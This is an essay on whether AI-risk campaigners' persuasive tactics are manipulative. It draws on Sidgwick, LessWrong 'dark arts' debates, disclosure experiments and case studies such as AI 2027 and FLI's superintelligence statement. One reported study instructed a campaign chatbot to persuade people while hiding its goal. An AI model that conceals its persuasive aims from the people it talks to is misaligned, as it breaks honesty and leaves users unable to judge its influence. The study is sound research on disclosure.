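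Sidgwick explained this by comparing lying with celibacy. Both would be disastrous if everyone practised them. Society can safely announce that anyone may remain celibate, because the desire to marry will keep most people from doing so. But it cannot safely announce that anyone may lie when lying is useful, because people are restrained mainly by their feeling against lying, which would fade once they all agreed that lying was legitimate. A utilitarian who tells a rare, beneficial lie therefore has a respectable motive for hiding it. Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to his own doctrine and concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

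If Sidgwick is right, a campaigner's reluctance to be open need not be a sign of guilt. But his argument is about whether a secret act is right, and a right act can still be manipulative. Susser and colleagues make this point about Sunstein's case of someone who uses hidden influence to rescue a kidnapping victim. They agree that the manipulation might be justified, but say it would still be manipulation and would still do harm that the rescuer has to weigh against the benefit. So Sidgwick's argument might excuse campaigners for using the resetting clock, but it gives them no ground for denying that the clock manipulates visitors.

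### Does the risk of extinction justify concealment?

An advocate who believes that AI may kill everyone can make that excuse sound compelling. With about 8 billion people alive, a concealed tactic that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average, without counting anyone not yet born. The downside is that a few thousand people sign a petition sooner than they otherwise would, for a cause that the advocate thinks will save them too. If hidden influence is justified to rescue one person from a kidnapper, it seems odd to have more scruples when 8 billion lives are at stake. Bovens, who was not thinking of extinction, also observed that people have fewer qualms about a nudge when the problem is more urgent.

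Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where people have long discussed AI risk, have argued about this under the name of "dark arts". The forum's *Dark Arts* page describes these as techniques that use deception or manipulation to make people believe things for reasons unconnected with truth. In 2010 a member called BenAlbahari defended them in *Great Product. Lousy Marketing*. He argued that people with true ideas were failing to sell them, and that renouncing effective persuasion in a world full of persuaders was like asking the police to give up their weapons. "A necessary evil is not evil", he wrote. The post also quotes a narrower exception from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky allowed, with regret, that if an eloquent persuader has already obscured an issue, an honest informer may need to be equally eloquent, but no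 more so. Eloquence is very different from a fake deadline, though an advocate facing a super PAC's advertisements might be tempted to use this exception to justify one.

High stakes support this argument less than they appear to, because they magnify the damage from exposure as well as the gain. In the invented petition, 50 of every 1,000 visitors sign without a clock and 80 sign with one, so with 100,000 visitors the resetting clock raises the total from 5,000 signatures to 8,000. If a journalist's discovery of the trick would lead the parliamentary committee to ignore the whole petition, then the clock is worth using, counting only signatures, as long as the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. If the scandal would also make allied groups lose 45,000 signatures on their own petitions, the chance of discovery must be below about 6%. If each signature makes human survival a little more likely,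 then raising the value of survival a thousandfold multiplies both the gain and the damage by a thousand, so the 6% threshold does not change. Sidgwick's excuse also covers only acts that can be done in comparative secrecy, and the clock has little secrecy because anyone can revisit the web page after midnight and see that it has reset.

Trust can suffer even if nobody discovers a particular trick. One commenter on BenAlbahari's post asked him to consider what would happen when people heard that this was his attitude towards them. Advocates need the public to believe them about things most people cannot check, such as how an AI system behaved in a laboratory. If listeners know that advocates consider concealment justified whenever survival is at stake, they have reason to discount everything advocates say about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher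 Adrian Piper saw a similar problem in a society of perfect utilitarians. If everyone knew that people kept promises only when the calculation favoured it, they could no longer rely on one another's promises. Sidgwick's remedy is to hide the doctrine as well, but it is too late for that because people have been debating it on a public forum since at least 2010.

The advocates' opponents can use the same reasoning. Another commenter imagined someone who is convinced that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) cannot work, and who uses dark arts to persuade people to cancel their arrangements. If cryonics does work, this person has killed them while meaning well. BenAlbahari had replied to a cruder example, in which someone fakes evidence of a murder to discredit an opponent, that the means matter, and that framing a person for murder is far worse than ordinary rhetorical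 tricks. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the cryonics case, which involves the tricks he was defending. Someone who believes that advanced AI will cure cancer can likewise count the lives that a ban would cost, and use the total to justify the same fake clock.

Sidgwick conceded that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify lying while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to lie, because they would have no reason to expect the others to act differently. His excuse for lying is therefore available only to people with grounds for thinking they are exceptional. An advocate who knows that the other side is equally certain and equally alarmed has no such grounds.

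Some people on the forum define dark arts more narrowly, as techniques that work equally well for true and false beliefs. If both sides use these techniques, the side with more money or skill will win, whether or not it is right. Advocates who are confident that the evidence favours them should therefore want a debate in which evidence counts.

Other commenters doubted that the exception would stay rare. One suspected that "sometimes" is usually a rationalisation, as when people promise to use dark arts only until some crisis has passed. If the crisis is the risk of extinction, they can say at every stage that it is not over. Another commenter warned that people who acquire better beliefs but keep the same biases can easily be talked out of them by the next manipulator. BenAlbahari thought these people would still gain, because otherwise they would have had only bad ideas. He has a point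 if the campaign needs only one signature on one night. But a ban on superintelligence would have to keep its support for years, while opponents tried to win over the same people.

Finally, the excuse holds only if concealment is necessary. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay for people who work on AI risk, cites the warm response to a book on the subject as good evidence that people will listen to blunt warnings. This is modest support, because the author has a stake in the book and readers who welcomed it may already have been sympathetic. Still, the burden is on the advocate who wants to deceive people to show that honest warnings have failed.

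### Definition, proof or evidence

There are three ways to read a failed publicity test. On the most ambitious reading, failure defines manipulation, so an influence is manipulative if and only if it fails. If Susser and colleagues are right about the calorie articles, they count against this definition, because the articles manipulate the drinker and would probably still work after a confession. Nagging and guilt trips also count against it, because most people call them manipulative even though everyone involved can see what is going on.

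A more modest reading, close to Strudler's, is that any tactic that fails the test manipulates, though some manipulative tactics pass. The volunteer's photograph and the annoyed taxpayers are counterexamples to this, at least if failure means that the effect disappears when people learn about the technique. Strudler's claim is narrower, because he requires that the technique work *only* because people are unaware, and a fall in signatures does not establish that. A critic would have a very strong case for calling the tactic manipulative if they could show that people left because they had lost a mistaken reason for signing, and that the campaigner meant them to have it. Showing this takes much more evidence than showing that the tactic failed the test.

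The remaining reading, that failure is evidence of manipulation, is consistent with all of these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of manipulative tactics lose most of their effect when people understand them, and that 20% of innocent tactics do too, because of annoyance or accident. Someone who thinks a tactic is as likely to be manipulative as not should raise that probability from 50% to about 78% if the tactic fails the test. If it passes, they should lower the probability to about 27%, which still leaves a substantial chance that the tactic is manipulative.

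The critic's next findings can move the probability much further. It should rise close to certainty if visitors to the petition page say they left because the deadline was false, and drop back towards 50% if they say the notice irritated them. The campaigner's reluctance is weaker evidence by itself, since it may reflect shyness, a need for surprise or some unrelated offence. It counts for more when it has the same source as the lost signatures, as when a group hides the restart because it knows visitors would stop signing if they found out.

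## Do persuasive techniques stop working when people know how they work?

According to the effectiveness condition, a technique that depends on ignorance should lose its effect on people who understand it. Psychologists have tested this kind of prediction since the early 1960s, at first by warning people that a persuasive message was coming. Later researchers put notices beside cafeteria food and pre-ticked boxes, and in 2026 two researchers told people what instructions a campaign's chatbot had. Notices about pre-ticked boxes have made little difference, while the notice about the chatbot halved its influence.

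### Measuring what a disclosure costs

Suppose a campaign group has made a two-minute video calling for a ban on superintelligence, with slow, ominous music under the last scene. Researchers divide volunteers at random into four groups and afterwards ask everyone whether they support a ban. The groups have to be random because people who choose to read about a video's persuasive methods are probably more suspicious of it than people who don't. With invented results, the experiment might look like this:

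| Group | What people see | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | 40% |
| Message | The video | 52% |
| Disclosure | The video, after the notice "We play slow music because it makes viewers more worried, and we want you to support a ban" | 49% |
| Harmless notice | The video, after the notice "We add subtitles because they help viewers follow the argument, and we want you to support a ban" | 51% |

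The video raises support by 12 points when viewers see it without a notice and by 9 points when they have read about the music. The share of effect retained is the effect with disclosure divided by the effect without it:

(49 − 40) / (52 − 40) = 9/12 = 0.75

A share of 1 means that disclosure did not reduce the effect, and a share of 0 means that disclosure eliminated it. The share can exceed 1 if the notice itself persuades people, and it can fall below 0 if the notice leaves people more opposed to the ban than they would have been without the video.

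The experiment needs the harmless notice because any mention of persuasion may cause distrust. The notice about subtitles gives the same goal as the notice about music, but describes a technique that nobody minds. In the example, it lowers support for the campaign by 1 point. So of the 3 points that the campaign loses by disclosing the music, 1 comes from reading about persuasion at all and 2 come from the music. If support had fallen to 49% after either notice, there would have been no reason to blame the music. Without the harmless notice, a critic may end up condemning every technique they test.

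The share of 0.75 also describes the whole video, including its arguments, which nobody has called manipulative. To isolate the music's effect, the researchers would need a fifth group that watches the video without music. If 48% of that group supported a ban, the music would be adding 4 points, and only 1 of those points would remain after disclosure. A message can therefore keep three quarters of its effect even when the technique in question keeps only one quarter.

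The 3-point loss could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap between 52% and 49% is about 4.4 points either way, and the true share of the effect retained could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss, the researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group, or 17,600 in all four. A campaign that spends millions on advertising could recruit that many, but a volunteer chapter probably couldn't. Asking people for their opinion both before and after the video makes a smaller experiment more precise, though the question beforehand may make them more wary.

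If the video had raised support by only 1 point, a small chance difference in any group could have pushed the share of the effect that remained after disclosure to 3 or to −2. A study can test whether disclosure weakens a technique only if the technique works without disclosure.

### Notices beside pre-ticked boxes

Bovens guessed that cafeteria layouts and similar nudges "work best in the dark", and many researchers have since tested this. Their experiments usually involve a default, the option people get unless they change it. For example, a box that gives part of a participant's payment to charity may already be ticked, and some participants read a notice explaining why.

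*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 117 measured effects and 15,855 participants. In studies that measured behaviour, people who read a notice about the nudge were slightly more likely to do what it encouraged. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.23), roughly enough to raise the share of people making a choice from 50% to 55%. The notices made no clear difference to people's attitudes and feelings.

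Disclosure probably doesn't strengthen nudges in general, though. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and the smaller studies in this collection did report larger gains from disclosure. Two standard corrections for this bias lowered the average effect of disclosure to −0.09 and −0.04, neither of which differs reliably from zero. A third raised it to 0.40, so the size of any gain is unclear. Bruns and colleagues also suspect that the gain is partly due to several notices that openly asked participants to help the researchers. Measuring how much of a nudge's effect remains after disclosure requires a comparison group that saw no nudge. When they looked only at studies with such a group, they found no difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges.

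The absence of a large loss is harder to explain away, because even the most pessimistic correction puts the loss at no more than about 0.27 standard deviations. But 103 of the 117 effects come from defaults, and only two of the studies, both involving food, took place in the field.

Michaelsen (2024) reviewed much of the same research in *Transparency and nudging* and raised doubts about whether participants understood the notices. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what the notice had said. In a pair of experiments on defaults, about a third of participants noticed the pre-ticked option without help, and almost 60% noticed it when a notice pointed it out. The notice therefore alerted only about a quarter of participants to an option they would otherwise have missed.

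When people miss a disclosure, a technique can look much more resistant to awareness than it is. Suppose a default moves 20 of every 100 people who don't notice it and nobody who does. If a third of people notice it unaided, it moves about 13 in 100. If 60% notice it after a disclosure, it still moves 8 in 100. The default then keeps about three-fifths of its effect, although it has no effect on people who notice it. Michaelsen cites a few studies in which participants who were aware of the nudge behaved much like the others, so defaults may still work on people who know about them, but these studies are too few to settle the question.

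Participants also had reasons to go along with a disclosed nudge that a member of the public would lack. In many experiments, the researchers themselves nudged participants to answer extra survey questions without pay. One notice said that complying would guarantee that "we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". People recruited through online panels depend on researchers to approve their work and sometimes to pay them, so they may have read the notice as an order. In one study, the disclosure influenced behaviour on its own, apparently more strongly than the default it was supposed to explain.

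Disclosure did weaken a few of the nudges. In one experiment, where donating from a 50-cent bonus was the default, 62% of participants gave something to charity without disclosure and 50% did with it. In another, where participants imagined fitting out an apartment, disclosure made them less likely to accept a default of luxury features but not a default of environmentally friendly ones. A third experiment tried to steer participants towards a risky lottery by telling them what most others had chosen, and this worked less well once the researchers disclosed it. Michaelsen speculates that the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the nudge matches what people want anyway. The apartment experiment is consistent with this, since someone who learns that a landlord is steering them towards luxury has a reason to resist, whereas someone who wants to help the environment may be glad of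 the reminder.

When researchers in these studies told people about a nudge in advance, people mostly thought no worse of whoever was responsible. But in two experiments, people's opinions fell when they learned about the nudge only after making their choice. A campaigner who expects a journalist to reveal a technique eventually may therefore hurt their reputation less by revealing it first.

### Warnings before a speech

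An older line of research is closer to campaigning, since it concerns messages that argue for something. Experimenters warned some participants that a message was coming and gave others the same message without warning. The message usually contradicted what the participants already believed.

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined these experiments. Across 17 studies, messages persuaded people who had been warned 0.38 standard deviations less than people who had not. Seven studies also had a group that received neither warning nor message. People who received both were 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group, so the warnings reduced persuasion but did not eliminate it.

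Adding the two figures suggests that an unannounced message would have moved people by about 0.59, so the share of effect retained is 0.21/0.59, or roughly 0.36. This estimate is crude because the figures come from overlapping but different sets of studies, and because the 0.21 is indistinguishable from zero in a statistical model that allows for real differences between studies. Results vary widely between experiments. The same calculation gives a share of about 0.6 for a Japanese psychologist's experiment from 1986 and about 0.3 for one from 1996, while in a 1974 experiment by Hollander the warning seemed to make the message more persuasive.

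Warnings reduced persuasion far more when the topic affected people directly. In six experiments, researchers varied how much the topic mattered to participants, often by telling students that their university would introduce a new policy soon or only years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered more and by almost nothing when it mattered less. They also had little effect when people were given a distracting task between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that resistance comes from careful thought, because people use the warning to prepare arguments for what they already believe.

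A warning can also briefly shift people towards the view they are about to hear. When researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the message, the shift was 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think participants were trying to avoid looking gullible later. An experimenter who measured opinions only before the message would conclude that disclosure helps persuasion.

But none of this shows that the messages were manipulative. The warnings described the message's topic, its position or the intention to persuade, not a particular technique. Warnings that gave only the topic and position produced about as much resistance (0.42) as warnings that gave only the intention to persuade (0.45). Anyone who says "I'm going to argue that your university should make you sit an extra exam" gives this sort of warning, and nobody would call the argument manipulative if they left that sentence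 out. The harmless notice is meant to detect this loss of effect, and a publicity test without it would count ordinary arguments as failures.

Training in how to recognise a bad technique seems to work more selectively. In 2002 the psychologists Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to tell advertisements that use a real expert from advertisements that present a non-expert as an authority. Afterwards the students found the false authorities less persuasive and the real ones more persuasive. The effectiveness condition needs this pattern if it is to separate manipulation from fair persuasion. A later experiment in the same series found that resistance was strongest when the researchers first showed students that such advertisements had fooled them personally. Learning only that a technique fools other people may therefore not count as full knowledge of how it works.

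### Labels and notices on political messages

Since 2024, researchers have tested disclosures on political messages directly, many of them because lawmakers want AI systems to identify themselves. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, readers moved 9.74 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale.

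The AI label made no detectable difference. Readers who saw it moved 0.11 points more than readers who saw no label, with an interval from about −1.7 to 2.0, so the label could have reduced the message's effect by at most about a fifth. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the label told most readers something new.

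The messages probably stayed persuasive despite the label because they relied on evidence. Gallegos and colleagues asked the AI model to cite facts and expert opinion, and they suggest that such messages are credible whoever writes them. They expect a label might weaken a message more if it were full of vivid imagery or personal stories. They also picked topics on which few people held strong views.

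Hidden targeting is a more suspect technique, because it uses what a campaign knows about someone to choose the appeal most likely to work on that person. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of political advertisements tailored to people's personalities, in which some participants saw a popup warning about the tailoring. The tailored advertisements were more persuasive than the untailored ones, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Personality targeting therefore passes a publicity test that asks only whether a technique still works once people know about it. Many people would still object to it, as they might object to a friend who had secretly read their diary before asking them for a favour.

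The experiment closest to a real campaign had a different result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that this was its goal. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

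Participants moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label, and only 6.3 points with the instructions. This reduction did not seem to depend on what they had thought of the policy beforehand. The plain label probably had no effect because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts, and argue that a disclosure changes people's reactions when it reveals an intention they did not know about.

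The share of effect retained is 6.3/12.6, or 0.5. This assumes that nobody would have changed their answer without talking to the chatbot, since the experiment had no group that saw no message. If answering the same question twice had moved everyone by 2 points, the share would be 4.3/10.6, or about 0.41. The true share in a real campaign could be lower still, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, whereas a member of the public who reads its instructions can close the window. If a fifth of people did so and kept their old opinion, the average shift with disclosure would fall to about 5.0 points and the share to 0.4.

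The chatbot's declared method was to use facts and evidence, as rational persuasion does, so the result does not clearly show that it failed the publicity test, even partly. One explanation is that participants saw the instruction telling it to hide its goal as a sign that it could not be trusted, and so discounted facts they could not check. That would be a sensible reaction, and the fault would lie in the concealment rather than the use of evidence. Another explanation is that people argue back against anyone who announces that they want to persuade them, as the forewarning studies suggest. Participants who saw the instructions did report arguing back more, though they were not noticeably angrier.

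The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the notice revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instructions to conceal the goal all at once. It would have helped to test another notice that gave the goal and method but said the chatbot would admit to the goal if asked. If that notice also halved the effect, even an honest campaign would lose much of its persuasive power by announcing its purpose. If the effect stayed the same, that would suggest the original drop came from learning about the concealment.

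Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it than participants who saw only the AI label. This has some bearing on the willingness condition, since a campaign that expects this reaction will be reluctant to publish the instructions. A campaign that didn't instruct its chatbot to hide anything would have less to fear from publishing them.

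People's opinion of a message can also fall while its effect on them stays the same. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly adapted its replies to signals from participants' bodies, and told participants about the sensing halfway through the session. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions on the issues moved about as much as before. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings. Still, a campaigner who asks a focus group "Would this still persuade you if you knew how it worked?" is collecting ratings of this kind, which may be a poor guide to whether the message would still persuade them.

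### From the cafeteria to a campaign video

Defaults keep working after disclosure for reasons that mostly do not apply to campaign messages. They work partly because changing them takes effort, even after someone explains them, and partly because people take them as recommendations, which a notice can make clearer. The resetting clock on the petition page relies on a false belief, which an honest notice corrects. So the studies of defaults give campaigners no reason to expect a technique based on a mistake to survive disclosure.

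Among the nudges in the review by Bruns and colleagues, the ones most like a campaign message supply information, for example about what other people do. The review has only nine measurements of how disclosing such nudges affected behaviour. Disclosure changed their effect by an average of −0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.06. This is too little evidence to show whether disclosure weakens them. The idea that disclosure strengthens nudges rests mainly on evidence from defaults, and these nine measurements don't support it.

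Advocacy also differs from nudge experiments in who sends the message and how much is at stake. Participants in those experiments were usually dealing with a university researcher they had no reason to oppose, and they had little to lose. A group calling for a ban on superintelligence has opponents, who can quote its disclosure against it. Someone who loses a few cents to a charity default may not mind, but someone who has emailed their representative and told their friends that AI may kill everyone has committed far more. That person might be much angrier to discover a trick, or might be too invested to care.

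Forewarning research carries over better, since it involves arguments that people disagree with. It suggests that disclosure will reduce persuasion most when the audience feels personally affected and has time to think. Disclosure might therefore weaken a video about AI taking the viewer's job next year more than one about extinction at some unknown date, even if both use the same techniques. This is a guess, because the studies that varied how much a topic mattered used topics like exams and student fees. Human extinction would matter to everyone, but it may not feel as pressing as an upcoming exam.

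None of the experiments described here was designed to test warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. The chatbot study is the nearest substitute, but it differs from most such warnings in several ways. Participants could question the chatbot, whereas viewers can't question a video. The study used 60 issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the conversation, whereas a campaign for a ban needs support that lasts for years. A viewer may remember a video next month and forget the notice that came with it, in which case the disclosure would reduce persuasion less than it first seemed to. Many warnings also come from people whose purpose is obvious. A page headed with a demand to ban superintelligence already makes clear that its owners want a ban, so disclosing that intention should change little. Disclosure could have more effect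 for a film that looks like ordinary journalism.

Techniques also differ in whether knowing how they work can stop them from working. For example, repeating a claim may still make it seem true to people who know that repetition has this effect.

The experiments also affect how much a failed test should count against a tactic. Under the invented assumption that 20% of innocent tactics fail, a failure raised a critic's suspicion from 50% to about 78%. The real rate could be higher, because warnings weaken ordinary arguments, and even a chatbot told to use facts lost half its effect when people saw its instructions. If 50% of innocent tactics fail, the same critic should be only about 58% confident, which is weak grounds for an accusation. Comparing the disclosure with a harmless notice would lower the failure rate for innocent tactics, because losses from people's general dislike of persuasion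 would no longer count as failures.

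## How do fear, stories and expert statements fare?

The resetting clock fails the publicity test because the group behind it hides a fact. Campaigners who use a frightening image, a story, a blunt title or a list of famous signatories hide much less, since the audience can see the whole thing. But the audience usually can't see how the campaigner chose it. They don't know whether the campaigner thinks the fear is deserved, how likely the storyteller thinks the story is, whom the organisers asked to sign, or which other wordings they rejected. An honest disclosure would include this information.

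We can only infer whether these tactics would still work if campaigners disclosed them, using experiments on similar techniques. Campaigners' willingness to disclose them is sometimes easier to judge, because several have already published something close to the disclosure they would have to add.

### Fear, and whether the campaigner believes in it

Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a page on which online creators with more than 300 million subscribers ask for signatures. It says AI could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity and "could also be the last".

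Suppose two groups illustrate a warning about AI with the same photograph of an overgrown school playground. The first group believes that AI could kill everyone. It could add the sentence "We chose this image because it is frightening, and we think the fear is warranted." The second group wants signatures and has never looked into whether the danger is real. If it were honest, it would write "We chose this image because it is frightening, and we would have used it whatever the facts were."

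The believers would probably keep most of the photograph's effect. People flinch at horror films they know are fiction, so knowing why someone chose a picture is unlikely to stop it from being unpleasant. Viewers can also check the sentence's claim that the fear is warranted. The group would lose some support because any mention of persuasion makes people generally wary.

The cynics' photograph would still be unpleasant, but people tend to take an alarming message as a sign that somebody has found something alarming. Anyone who read the cynics' sentence would learn that nobody had looked, so signatures would probably fall much further. Both predictions are inferences.

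The willingness condition separates the groups more clearly, because no campaign would print the cynics' sentence. Cynics could lie and print the believers' sentence, but a journalist could catch this by asking what would make the group take the photograph down. A group that answers "if we came to think the risk was below one in a million" has made its use of fear depend on the facts, and people can hold it to that answer. If the group can't imagine taking the photograph down, it would use it whatever the facts, even if nobody there has admitted this.

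People disagree about whether appeals to fear are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists heightening someone's fear among the tactics commonly called manipulation. People who disagree about the odds of extinction will also disagree about the believers' photograph, but they can all condemn the cynics, who would have used it whatever the odds.

A frightening picture may lead people to read an argument they would have scrolled past, or it may get them to sign without one. An experimenter could find out which by showing each visitor either strong or flimsy evidence, with or without the picture above it. If, for example, the picture adds 30 signatures per 1,000 visitors when the evidence is strong and 4 when it is flimsy, it mainly draws attention to the evidence, which then persuades people. If it adds 30 in both cases, the extra signatures come from fear rather than the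 evidence. On the Team Human page, the signature form comes before the explanation of the problem, so visitors can sign without reading any reasons, although many may have heard some in a creator's video.

### The year in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the next few years in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills humanity. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, told Filan (2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

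An honest disclosure would cover both the storytelling and the date: "A popular blogger rewrote this to make it engaging. We think 2027 is the most likely single year for it to happen, but that it is more likely to happen later."

The part about the date sounds contradictory, and many readers missed it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, yet there is a 75% chance that the event happens later. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2029.

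The authors' real forecasts were lopsided in the same way. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives their median forecasts for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the scenario's title has an innocent explanation, since Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024.

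*AI 2027* disclosed much of this at the start. It credited the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting its authors' material "in an engaging style" and joked that the fun parts were his and the boring parts theirs. It also called the story one of many possible futures. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The caveats did not reach everyone. *Inc.* later ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and the Daily Mirror had also implied that the authors were confident of that year. The authors conceded that they had not reported their medians "very prominently". In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were later.

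The story would probably keep most of its force after a prominent disclosure, since readers already know that someone wrote it to hold their attention. The date would probably lose more, because readers who learn that 2027 is only the most likely year in a wide range have less reason to think the crisis is imminent. Researchers could test these inferences by extending the experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages. The passages included a vivid scenario set in the near future, an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. Another group could read the scenario with a disclosure.

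A detailed scenario adds reasons when it shows how one event could lead to another, because readers can pick out a step and dispute it. AI 2027 invited such disputes by announcing prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But detail can also replace reasons. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true, even though every added detail may make it feel more real. A good disclosure would therefore mention that any path described so precisely, including its own, is unlikely.

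The authors' later conduct is good evidence that they meet the willingness condition. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to December 2030 and Lifland's to 2035, and both said so publicly while the title was still "AI 2027". Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their story, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Lifland also wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that his own median for AI that could replace human programmers had been 2030, while the model the group published with the scenario gave December 2028.

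The forecasts then moved back towards the title. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his median for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). An up-to-date notice beside the title would have made it look premature in January 2026 and roughly right by November, so campaigners who disclose a forecast need to give its date.

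### A title its authors mean literally

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write of the central claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." The full claim has conditions that the title omits: the superintelligence is built using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI.

They could honestly add, "We chose a blunt title because people notice it, and we mean it literally, as long as the builders use anything like today's methods." The title would probably keep its effect, though this is an inference. Readers know that authors and publishers choose titles to attract attention, and the condition offers little reassurance while companies use today's methods. Disclosure might even strengthen the title, because readers who had assumed it was an exaggeration would learn that the authors believe it. The missing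 conditions matter more to someone choosing between a permanent ban and a pause while researchers look for safer methods.

Yudkowsky seems willing to explain himself. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the message might turn some people off, but that someone "just has to say what's actually happening". He has already denied hyperbole in print, which is half of the disclosure.

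A March 2026 event at Harvard provides some evidence of how people respond when they hear the book's case together with objections to it. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people, whose average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

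Two people are too few to show that the message works only on the uninformed, as critics might conclude, and knowing the arguments about AI is different from knowing how a campaigner uses a title. The attendees had also chosen to come, Soares was judging the effect of his own talk, and there was no comparison group. Still, newcomers moved upwards even though they heard objections, and they might not have if the case had depended on hiding those objections.

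Even after the event, the average estimate was far below the near-certainty in the title. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% on a similar question, although it did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The title is therefore a poor guide to what most researchers think, but that does not make it manipulative, because the authors present it as their own view.

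### Names on a statement

In October 2025 FLI launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

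Hinton's signature is a reason to take the danger seriously, because he knows far more about AI than most people. A long list of signatures is a further reason if it shows that many experts agree, but whether it does depends on how the organisers gathered the names. Suppose 300 experts sign a statement. Readers see the same 300 names whether the organisers asked 320 experts and nearly all of them signed, or asked 3,000 and nine out of ten didn't.

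FLI's president, Max Tegmark, has disclosed some of what happened. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he writes that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign and that none did. He also writes that an employee at one top company would have signed but feared the professional consequences. Tegmark invited others with this worry to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. A comment on *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* describes circulating the 2025 statement "secretly" and suggests that the organisers had secured some major names first. This privacy is like the protesters' silence about their banner, because the organisers need it only until the launch and disclosing it afterwards would do them little harm.

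People sometimes decline to sign a statement they agree with. *Making legible* concerns a different statement, calling for a ban, which some AI safety researchers supported but did not sign. Some disliked an ambiguous word, some wanted it to mention their own concern, and others did not want to put themselves forward. The organisers argued that a short sentence for the general public cannot include every nuance, but they accepted that people have good reason not to sign a statement that misstates their views.

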